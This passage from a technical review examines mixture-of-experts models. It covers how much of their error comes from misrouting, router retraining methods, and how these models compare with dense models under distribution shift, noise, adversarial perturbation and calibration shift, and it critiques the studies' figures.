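Robust training reduced the damage by 4.3%, but the model is still nearly useless with the wrong experts. Its loss of 7.071 is equivalent to giving each correct token a probability below 0.1%, compared with about 4% under normal routing.

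The size of the loss in Teng and colleagues' test suggests that most middle-ranked experts were not plausible choices, though they describe them as plausible but not optimal. Real misrouting is usually milder. In Li and Wicker's noise experiments, for example, small disturbances mostly swapped a few experts near the cutoff. Teng and colleagues' test is therefore better evidence that the router's broad ranking is very informative than of the effects of real misrouting. Yoon and colleagues tested routes near the top of the ranking, where the differences are much smaller. Teng's and Yoon's results both fit a router that is good at ruling out most experts and much weaker at choosing between the last few candidates.

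It is also doubtful that robust training works by strengthening weak experts. With $\eta = 0.001$, the best setting for the smaller model, an expert whose running loss is higher than another's by 1 gets a weight only about 0.1% larger. Unless the attributed losses are in the hundreds, the weights $\mu$ stay practically equal, and the method would mainly give more weight to tokens that produce large expert outputs. If the output size is removed from the formula, nearly equal weights would turn the objective into the ordinary loss times a constant. The study's results fit this explanation: the average over five benchmarks was 61.4% without the output size, close to the 61.0% of ordinary training, and 62.6% with it. Teng and colleagues did not report the weights, so this explanation is an inference from the formula.

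An expert's average loss is also a poor measure of its ability, because it depends on which tokens the expert receives. An expert that handles surnames will have a higher loss than one that handles commas, however good it is. In the standard model, the busiest experts had the highest loss (3.176) and the least busy had the lowest (3.072), the opposite of what one would expect if neglected experts were weaker.

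To test robust training on unfamiliar data, Teng and colleagues used 60,000 examples from six families of benchmarks that were not in the training set. The mean loss did not improve (3.151 with standard training, 3.157 with robust training). Robust training narrowed the gap between the best and worst expert by 7%, from 1.018 to 0.947, and reduced the standard deviation of the experts' losses by 2%, but a narrower spread is of little use if the average prediction is no better. The benchmarks also may not be very unfamiliar, because the training data was a broad collection of web text. Teng and colleagues say they have not yet tested rare domains or highly unbalanced training data, where robustness should matter most.

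### How much of the error is misrouting?

One way to find a ceiling on what better routing could achieve is to choose routes using the correct answer. *C3PO* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025) did this by keeping the experts frozen and using gradient descent to adjust the routing weights for each test question, making the correct answer more likely. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, accuracy rose from 69.9% to 85.2% for OLMoE and from 66.4% to 80.8% for DeepSeekMoE, reducing errors by 51% and 43%.

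This has the same hindsight problem as choosing the best of 33 routes, but more severely. The procedure tunes many numbers to a single question using the known answer, and adjustments in the late layers can push the model towards the right option even if no expert holds the relevant knowledge. The true share of errors due to misrouting is probably well below half.

Li, Li and Zhou adjusted the weights without the answers, by lowering the loss on similar reference questions. Average accuracy rose to 79.2% for OLMoE and 74.4% for DeepSeekMoE. However, when Lyu and colleagues ran the same method on OLMoE with their own reference sets, it raised MMLU accuracy by only 1.3 points, compared with 7.7 in the original study, and lowered GPQA accuracy by 3 points. The setups differed in several ways, including the reference questions, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the gains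 clearly depend on the setup.

The strongest evidence for misrouting comes from retraining the routers on a larger amount of data. In a later paper, Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Routing Manifold Alignment Improves Generalization of Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, fine-tuned the routers in the last five layers on 49,000 labelled examples and kept the experts frozen. Besides the usual loss, they added a penalty

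$$\sum_{j} W_{ij}\, \lVert r_i - r_j \rVert^2$$

where $r_i$ is the set of routing weights for example $i$, the sum runs over similar examples $j$ that the model answered correctly, and $W_{ij}$ is larger for more similar ones. It pulls each question towards routes that worked for related questions.

DeepSeekMoE's average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 66.6% to 74.7%, which removes about a quarter of its errors. Fine-tuning the routers without the penalty gave 70.0%. Training a short prompt with all the weights frozen gave 68.7%, so learning the test format can't easily explain the whole gain. Accuracy also rose from 62.2% to 67.4% on one of the eight, the school mathematics test GSM8K, which the paper treats as out-of-distribution because the 49,000 examples contain no mathematics. So the new routes carried over to another kind of question, although the model had probably seen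 plenty of school mathematics in its original training.

Attempts to supply the missing training signal have had mixed results. In *Cross-Entropy Guided Routing in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Nahshan, Daniel and colleagues (2026), motivated by the work of Yoon and colleagues, add a small network that predicts an error score for each expert, and the router favours experts with lower scores. Training matches the weighted average of the chosen experts' scores to the loss on the next token. After fine-tuning, average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests exceeded that of a control with the same number of parameters by 2.3 points for Granite and 0.5 points for OLMoE.

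Most of the Granite gain comes from one test, MedMCQA, where the control averaged 37.4% with a standard deviation of 7.8 points over three runs. The average gain on the other three tests was 1.0 point. Training still measures the loss only for the experts that ran, so the error scores don't address the gap that Yoon and colleagues identified. Nahshan and colleagues say the scores do not estimate how other experts would have done.

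Weak experts and poor routes are also hard to separate because they train together. *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) swapped the routers between two versions of OLMoE, one trained with a fixed 8 experts per token and the other with a number that varied from 6 to 10. The routers' choices differed by only about 0.57 of the 8 experts per token. The fixed version improved when given the varied version's router, so routing accounted for some of the gain from varied training. The reverse swap made the varied version worse, and the best results needed the router and experts that had trained together.

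Misrouting probably explains a minority of errors on hard tokens. Methods that don't use the test answers raised average accuracy by between less than 1 point and about 9 points, and the larger gains come from one research group and use labelled examples. Most of the remaining errors could come from experts that lack the needed ability or from text that is unpredictable under any routing. The evidence is even weaker for unfamiliar inputs, because nearly all of these tests use exam questions, and the models have probably seen many similar ones in training.

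## Do mixture-of-experts models hold up under distribution shift as well as dense ones?

A mixture-of-experts model can still answer correctly when its router chooses experts poorly, and a dense model may fail on the same input. Researchers therefore have to compare the model's final scores with those of a similar dense model to find out whether routing hurts performance under distribution shift.

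### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers can match mixture-of-experts and dense models on active compute or on total parameters. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) matches total parameters because memory limits what developers can deploy.

The scaling studies found that mixtures usually outperform dense models at equal compute even on familiar data. A lead on shifted data may therefore reflect the same general advantage, so a comparison needs scores on both kinds of data. If a dense model scores 90% on familiar inputs and 70% on shifted ones, and a mixture scores 92% and 72%, the mixture is more accurate but no more robust, since both models lose 20 points. Comparing gains in points can also mislead, because the mixture's two-point gain removes a fifth of the dense model's errors on familiar inputs but only a fifteenth on shifted ones.

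The two models should also share their training data and starting weights. Few studies meet all of these conditions.

### Image classifiers on new kinds of picture

*Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Are Domain Generalizable Learners* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known case that mixture-of-experts models are robust to distribution shift. It uses DomainBed, a collection of image tests in which a model trains on some kinds of picture, such as photographs and cartoons, and then classifies a kind it hasn't trained on, such as sketches.

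The dense model was ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. The mixture replaced the feed-forward blocks in two late layers out of twelve with layers of six experts, two of which run on each patch. Every expert started as a copy of the block it replaced, so both models began from the same pretrained weights. The comparison is fair on compute, since the mixture needs 4.8 billion operations per image against 4.6 billion, but not on size, since it has 33.8 million parameters against 21.7 million.

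| Test set | What changes between training and testing | Dense accuracy | Mixture accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Style of picture | 86.2 | 88.1 |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 79.7 | 80.2 |
| OfficeHome | Style of picture | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| TerraIncognita | Location of a wildlife camera | 42.0 | 48.5 |
| DomainNet | Style of picture | 47.3 | 48.7 |
| SVIRO | Model of car | 89.6 | 90.3 |
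| Camelyon | Hospital that made the slide | 91.1 | 93.7 |
| FMOW | Region in a satellite image | 44.8 | 46.6 |

The mixture did better on all eight sets, by 2.2 points on average. The largest gain was on the wildlife cameras, where the dense transformer was unusually weak. ResNet-50, an ordinary convolutional network, scored 49.9% on that set after stronger pretraining, higher than the mixture's score.

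These scores cover only shifted data. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained on one of DomainNet's six styles at a time and tested on that style and the other five. Averaged over the six, accuracy on the training style was 66.2% for the dense model and 66.9% for the mixture. On the other styles, it was 27.9% for the dense model and 28.5% for the mixture. The mixture gained about as much on the training style as on the others, so in this experiment it was slightly more accurate but no more robust to shift.

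Li and colleagues conclude that the mixture's gain is much larger under shift, but one very low score dominates their average of relative improvements over ResNet-50. For models trained on paintings, accuracy on quick line drawings rose from 2.2% to 5.3%, a 141% relative improvement. Accuracy on the other four styles improved by 14% to 25%.

### The alignment argument

Li and colleagues also explain why experts should help. Training data often contains both a rule that still works under distribution shift and a shortcut that fails. Most photographs of elephants show grey skin, for example, but a line drawing keeps the ears, tusks and trunk without the color. Which rule a network learns depends partly on which one suits its architecture.

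An alignment value measures how well a network fits a rule, with lower values meaning a better fit. If the network has $n$ modules and the rule splits into $n$ steps, the value is $n$ times the number of examples that the hardest step needs. If the value for the rule that holds after the shift is no larger than the number of training examples, the network provably learns that rule and still follows it on shifted data. If the shortcut meets this condition instead, the network learns the shortcut and fails on shifted data.

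One experiment used artificial data with two cues, one in single pixels and one in whole patches, either of which was enough to predict the label in training. Of the two networks trained on this data, one was suited to pixel cues and the other to patch cues. Each failed completely once the cue it was suited to became misleading.

A mixture suits rules of the form "if the patch shows teeth, check for a curve". The router handles the condition and the experts handle the checks. With $N$ experts and at least as many experts as cases, the value is

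$$(N+1) \times \max(\text{examples for the hardest case},\ \text{examples for the router})$$

Suppose there are four cases, each needing 1,000 examples when learned separately, and the router needs 1,500. Multiply the number of experts plus one by the largest number of examples any part needs. Four experts give 5 × 1,500 = 7,500, while one feed-forward block that needs 10,000 examples to learn all four cases together gives 2 × 10,000 = 20,000. Eight experts give 9 × 1,500 = 13,500, so extra experts eventually make the fit worse.

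The proof assumes that shifted data contain only features present in the training data, so it covers changes in how common those features are but not inputs with new ones. This assumption fits DomainBed reasonably well, because the pretrained network already represents features such as ears and trunks.

In practice, the result also depends heavily on where the mixture layers go. Li and colleagues put them in every second block, the usual arrangement for in-distribution data, and tried both the standard linear router and a cosine router, which compares only the directions of vectors.

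| Design | Average accuracy on the first five sets |
|---|---|
| Dense | 65.5 |
| Experts in two late layers, cosine router | 67.9 |
| Experts in two late layers, linear router | 67.1 |
| Experts in every second layer, cosine router | 61.1 |
| Experts in every second layer, linear router | 59.9 |

With experts in every second layer, the mixture did worse than the dense model on all five sets. Li and colleagues say this is because the useful rules concern high-level features, which appear late in the network. A simpler cause may be their formula's use of the full softmax weights without rescaling. If two of six identical experts run and all six have nearly equal weights, the layer would return about a third of the original block's output. This would damage the pretrained network more in six layers than in two. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

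Later results on the same data are mixed. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proposes another mixture for DomainBed. Adding experts to the vision transformer raised its average on four of the datasets from 61.9% to 64.9%. For comparison, changing only the training method of a ResNet-50 raised its average on those datasets from 59.8% to as much as 61.9%. The dense transformer's scores in this paper match those of Li and colleagues exactly, including the error margins, so they are probably copied and don't confirm the baseline.

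Wong, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift*, put four small classifiers and a router on top of a ResNet-18 and trained the model on three PACS styles at a time. Its accuracy on the remaining style averaged 77.7%, compared with 77.3% for a single classifier on the same network. The mixture was 3 points better on sketches and 1.3 points worse on art, but both differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

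### Noise and corrupted images

*Sparse MoEs meet Efficient Ensembles* (2021), an early study of this question, found that vision transformers with expert layers were robust to dataset shift. In *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026) offer a theory of why this might happen when a mixture and a dense model have the same total number of parameters. In their account, a dense model picks up noise from every feature, while a mixture uses only the features that matter for the current input.

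Suppose, for example, that an input has four features, only one of which contains a signal, with variance 1, and that the right answer equals that signal. Every feature also contains noise with variance 0.25. A dense model has no router to identify the feature with the signal, so it gives all four the same weight, and the best weight is 0.5. A mixture has one expert per feature and a perfect router, and each expert's best weight is 0.8. Both models have four weights.

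| Situation | Dense model's squared error | Mixture's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise as in training | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Noise variance doubled | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| A false signal, twice as strong, appears in another feature and misleads the router | 1.50 | 3.72 |

The mixture does better in the first two rows, and noise hurts it less. In the last row, the mixture doesn't use the real signal at all and relies on the false one, while the dense model still uses half of the real one. Sun and colleagues derive the same trade-off in general. Their theory predicts that mixtures are robust to noise that leaves the route unchanged and fragile to changes that redirect it. In the forced-misrouting test, a language model's loss more than doubled, which fits the second prediction.

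Their experiments mostly agree with the theory but are not a clean test of it. They trained small classifiers on the hidden states of the language model T5-small and added strong noise. The routed classifiers lost less accuracy than the best dense alternative on three of four tasks, for example 7.7% against 10.3% on judging grammar. On sorting news articles, the routed classifiers lost the most of any method (7.8%, against 3.9% for the best method).

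Sun and colleagues also compared two image classifiers on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs. On clean images, the dense ViT-L/16 scored 84.3% and the sparse V-MoE-B/16 scored 84.8%. Under the strongest noise, the dense model scored 46.6% and the sparse model 59.7%. They attribute the gap to sparse routing and note that the sparse model has only 37% as many active parameters. However, the sparse model received images at 384 pixels a side and the dense model at 224. The larger images have 2.9 times as many patches, so the two models do roughly equal work per image. The higher resolution could also help against noise.

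Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, trained one network on motorway images and another on city images, then trained a gate to combine their labels for each pixel. On ambiguous road scenes absent from the training data, the mixture labelled pixels more accurately than a single network trained on all the images, and its confidence matched its accuracy better on most measures.

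The mixture runs two full networks, so it uses about twice as much compute as the single one. A plain average of the same two networks is a fairer comparison on compute, and the mixture beat that too. But the average is easy to beat on city scenes, because it gives half the weight to a network trained only on motorways. The gate's entropy was almost the same on familiar and unfamiliar scenes, so the improvement did not come from the gate recognising new scenes.

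### Small changes that flip the expert

Whether a small disturbance changes the route depends on the margin, the gap between the lowest score among the chosen experts and the highest score among the rest. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses this margin to relate errors in the hidden state to changes of route. In the four-expert example, the margin is 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9. As long as no score moves by 0.45 or more, the same two experts run.

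In practice, routers vary widely in how often their routes change. *L2R* (2026) added slight random noise to router inputs. A standard linear router kept the same top expert 97% of the time, compared with only 67% for a router that first compressed its input to a few dimensions. Limiting the effect of the input vector's length on the scores raised the compressed router to 98%. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), by contrast, found an average overlap of only 0.65 between the experts a language model's standard router chose before and after small noise was added.

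Kada, Yoshihashi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Routers Against Input Perturbations for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Vision Transformers*, showed how the experts chosen for parts of an image change as noise is gradually added. They trained the router with an extra loss to keep its choices steady. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.8% to 76.3% with two experts per patch and from 75.2% to 75.9% with one. These figures are for ordinary images, so they don't measure how well the model handles noisy ones.

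The face-recognition model in *FaceMoE* (2026) looks like a counterexample, but the evidence doesn't show that individual tokens stayed with their experts. The model's three experts each kept about a third of the tokens under several deliberate attacks, and the researchers conclude that its routing is robust. Each expert would still have about a third if every token moved from expert 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 or from 3 to 1.

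### Deliberate attacks

An adversarial attack tries to find the small change to an image that harms the model's performance most. The attacker adjusts every pixel slightly, usually over several steps, in whichever direction raises the model's loss. The altered image looks almost the same to a person.

According to Sun and colleagues' summary, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022) shows theoretically that a mixture can have a smaller Lipschitz constant than a dense model, which puts a tighter limit on how much a given change in the input can change its output. However, the proof uses a smooth mixture that runs every expert, so it doesn't cover the sudden jumps caused by top-k routing, which are the main reason to worry about attacks on a sparse model.

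*Robust Experts* (Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested ResNet classifiers whose late blocks were replaced with layers of expert blocks. The models were trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. With ordinary training, the mixtures withstood attacks only slightly better than the dense networks. Adversarial training, which uses attacked images as training examples, gave the mixtures a clear lead without lowering their accuracy on clean images.

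A single expert layer near the end of the network worked best, and a second one didn't reliably help. Li and colleagues also found that experts worked best in late layers, although they were testing on new image styles. Robustness improved with up to eight experts and then declined, possibly because each expert received too few images.

These models did not always owe their robustness to routing. With one common balancing loss, the router collapsed onto a few experts, which then received most of the adversarial training. Some of these experts, when used alone on every image, withstood attacks better than the full model with its gate.

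### New combinations of familiar things

Ticinovic and Han (2026), in *Expert Collapse and Compositional Failure in Simple Multimodal MoE*, studied whether experts learn ideas that a model can recombine. They built a model with one expert for images and one for text, trained it on each kind of data separately to force the experts to specialise, and then fine-tuned it on both together.

The first step worked, but fine-tuning overwrote the specialisation. The model's hidden states were no longer grouped by concept but by whether the input was an image or text. Ticinovic and Han trace this to experts collapsing within a layer. Even while specialised, the experts represented whole objects, such as a car, and failed to attach attributes such as colour.

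A model that represents "red car" as one unit has no part it can reuse for a car in an unusual colour. This result casts doubt on the idea that experts will act as reusable parts. But dense models that combine images and text also often confuse which colour belongs to which object, so the failure can't be attributed to routing alone. The testbed also had only two experts, split by type of input, which makes it very different from a language model with dozens of experts per layer.

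### Calibrated experts, uncalibrated mixture

Distribution shift can damage a model's calibration as well as its accuracy. A model is calibrated if events it assigns a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Wong and colleagues ask whether a mixture of calibrated experts stays calibrated when the mix of inputs changes.

In their setting, each expert $k$ gives a probability $f_k(x)$ and the router gives it a weight $r_k(x)$. The model's prediction is $f(x) = \sum_k r_k(x) f_k(x)$. They assume that each expert is calibrated on its own view of the training data, where each input counts in proportion to the expert's weight on it:

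$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r_k(X)\,(Y - f_k(X)) \mid f_k(X) = p \,\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } p$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Under hard routing, where one expert handles each input, a mixture of calibrated experts stays calibrated under a wide class of shifts. It is enough that the frequency of the event doesn't change for any given pair of expert and confidence level. Suppose expert 1 predicts 70% on its inputs, expert 2 predicts 20% on its own, and both match the true rates. If only the split changes, so that expert 1 gets nine tenths of the inputs instead of half, both predictions still match. Other shifts can break calibration. If expert 1 predicts 50% for two equally common kinds of input whose true rates are 60% and 40%, a shift towards either kind makes it miscalibrated.

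Under soft routing, several experts share each input, and merely changing how often they share can break calibration. In this invented example, two experts both say 50% on three kinds of input:

| Kind of input | Weight on expert 1 | Weight on expert 2 | True rate | Share in training | Share after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 60% | one third | 10% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30% | one third | 80% |
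| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 60% | one third | 10% |

In training, the average true rate is 50%, which matches the mixture's prediction, so the mixture is calibrated. Expert 1 is also calibrated on its weighted view, because (0.8 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.2 × 60) / 1.5 = 50, and the same holds for expert 2. After the shift, the event happens 36% of the time but the model still predicts 50%, even though the true rate, weights and predictions for each kind of input are unchanged. The true rate in each expert's weighted view also falls to 36%, so the experts' calibration in training offered no protection.

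Wong and colleagues state the general rule for a configuration $S$, meaning the full list of weights and expert predictions for an input. Write $m(S)$ for the true rate in that configuration and $a(S)$ for how many times more common it becomes. The gap between the true rate and the prediction $p$ is then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\,a(S)\,(m(S) - p) \mid f = p\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,a(S) \mid f = p\,]}$$

In the example, $a$ is 0.3, 2.4 and 0.3, and the formula gives −0.14, the same 14-point drop. The prediction stays calibrated under every such shift only if it is right in each configuration separately, a much stronger requirement than being right on average.

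The definitions also imply that calibrated experts that disagree can't form a calibrated soft mixture, even on the training data. Suppose two experts have equal weight. On 30% of inputs both predict 80% and the event always happens. On another 30% both predict 20% and it never happens. On the remaining 40%, one predicts 80% and the other 20%. Each expert gives the higher prediction on half of these inputs, and the event happens half of the time whichever one is higher. Each expert's 80% predictions therefore come true 80% of the time. But the event always happens when the average is 80%, so the mixture is underconfident. A shift that changes how often the experts disagree changes the size of this error.

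### The remedy and how well it works

Wong and colleagues can't observe which configurations will become more common, so they train the model to cope with a shift towards its worst examples. In each batch, an example with loss $L_i$ gets the weight

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\eta L_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta L_j}}$$

where $\eta$ sets how strongly training favours hard examples. With losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0 and $\eta = 1$, the weights are 0.11, 0.16 and 0.73. The filtered version of the method keeps the ordinary loss on every example and adds the weighted loss only where routing seems to matter. It selects examples on which the mixture does worse than its best expert or the experts disagree substantially.

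The table gives the calibration error on the hardest or most shifted data, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Test data | Single classifier | Plain mixture | Mixture with each expert calibrated separately | Robust training | Filtered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that people find ambiguous | 0.276 | 0.281 | 0.262 | 0.074 | 0.122 |
| Online comments that mention identity groups | 0.105 | 0.108 | 0.101 | 0.037 | 0.040 |
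| Sketches, after training on other styles | 0.217 | 0.183 | 0.190 | 0.033 | 0.065 |

Calibrating the experts separately helped little or not at all, as the theory predicts, but both versions of the remedy helped a lot. The remedy sometimes lowered accuracy on images. Robust training reduced it from 63.7% to 61.2% on the ambiguous photographs, and from 76.7% to 69.2% on art after training on other styles. The filtered version reduced it less, to 62.4% and 73.2%.

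The single classifier was about as badly calibrated as the plain mixture on all three tests, so soft routing can't be the main source of the calibration error in these experiments. Both models are probably overconfident, as neural networks often are. Wong and colleagues applied their training method only to mixtures, so a single classifier trained the same way might improve just as much.

The theorem applies to language models only by analogy. Top-k routing with two or more experts combines the chosen experts with soft weights, but those experts output vectors for later layers to process rather than probabilities. Wong and colleagues expect the problem to persist, and perhaps grow, in large sparse models because more experts allow more configurations, but they have not tested this.

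### Language models

In *MoE-RBench*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran the closest thing to a matched test of full language models. They paired three mixture-of-experts models with dense models that have about as many active parameters, and fine-tuned each model to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They then tested the models on ordinary reviews and on ten altered versions, some with words replaced and others rewritten in the style of tweets, Shakespeare, the Bible or poetry.

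| Dense model and mixture | Ordinary reviews, dense | Ordinary reviews, mixture | Altered reviews, dense | Altered reviews, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base and Switch-base | 93.8 | 94.5 | 88.8 | 90.2 |
| Pythia-410M and MoLM-350M | 92.4 | 94.4 | 87.0 | 89.4 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B and LLaMA-MoE-3B | 96.8 | 96.6 | 90.8 | 91.1 |

All three mixtures beat their dense partners on the altered reviews, by 0.4 to 0.8 points more than on ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues say that MoLM gained about 1.7 times as much on altered reviews as on ordinary ones, but their scores show gains of 2.4 points on altered reviews and 2.0 on ordinary ones, a ratio of 1.2. MoLM made 26% fewer errors than Pythia on ordinary reviews and 18% fewer on altered ones, so its relative reduction in errors was smaller under shift.

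A test of whether one sentence follows from another gave a clearer result. Chen and colleagues trained on the standard examples and tested on a harder set that leaves out questions a model can answer from superficial cues. The mixtures' advantage was 1.1, 1.3 and −0.7 points on the standard test and 2.2, 3.7 and 0.4 on the harder one. In the BERT mixture described earlier, by contrast, learned routing weights did worse than equal weights when a shortcut failed. But that study compared ways of combining the same experts, so it doesn't show how a dense model would have done.

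The mixtures store many more weights than the dense models they are paired with, which could explain their lead. Chen and colleagues argue that extra size alone should help equally on ordinary and altered text. Their scores for a larger dense model partly support this. Pythia-1.4B beat Pythia-410M by 2.7 points on ordinary reviews and by 2.0 on altered ones, whereas the mixtures' lead was larger on altered text.

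The models are less closely matched than they appear in the table. LLaMA-MoE was built by splitting up the weights of LLaMA-2-7B and continuing its training, so it inherits what a much larger dense model learned, while OpenLLaMA-3B was trained separately. Settings also matter as much as architecture. In sentence-inference tests, randomly switching off 20% of each expert's values during training, rather than 10%, raised Switch-base's accuracy on shifted data from 49.4% to 52.2%, but raised its accuracy on familiar data by only 0.2 points. Chen and colleagues also cite two 2021 studies in which mixtures did worse than dense models on some reasoning tasks, despite similar pretraining perplexity.

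They attribute the robustness to the routing. When they compared the routes of original and altered reviews, the differences were concentrated in MoLM's middle layers, and they propose that these layers adapt to the new style while the first and last layers preserve the meaning. But routes would also change if unfamiliar wording confused the router. To distinguish between these explanations, they would have to force the altered reviews through the original routes and see whether accuracy fell.

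There seems to be no newer matched comparison of full language models under shift. The three mixtures in *MoE-RBench* have at most 32 experts per layer and no more than 3 billion active parameters, and none uses the balancing biases that many leading models now have. Researchers could run a new comparison with models matched on total parameters and training budget, as in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*. They would need to leave one language or subject out of the training data, then report the loss both on text like the training data and on text of the omitted kind.
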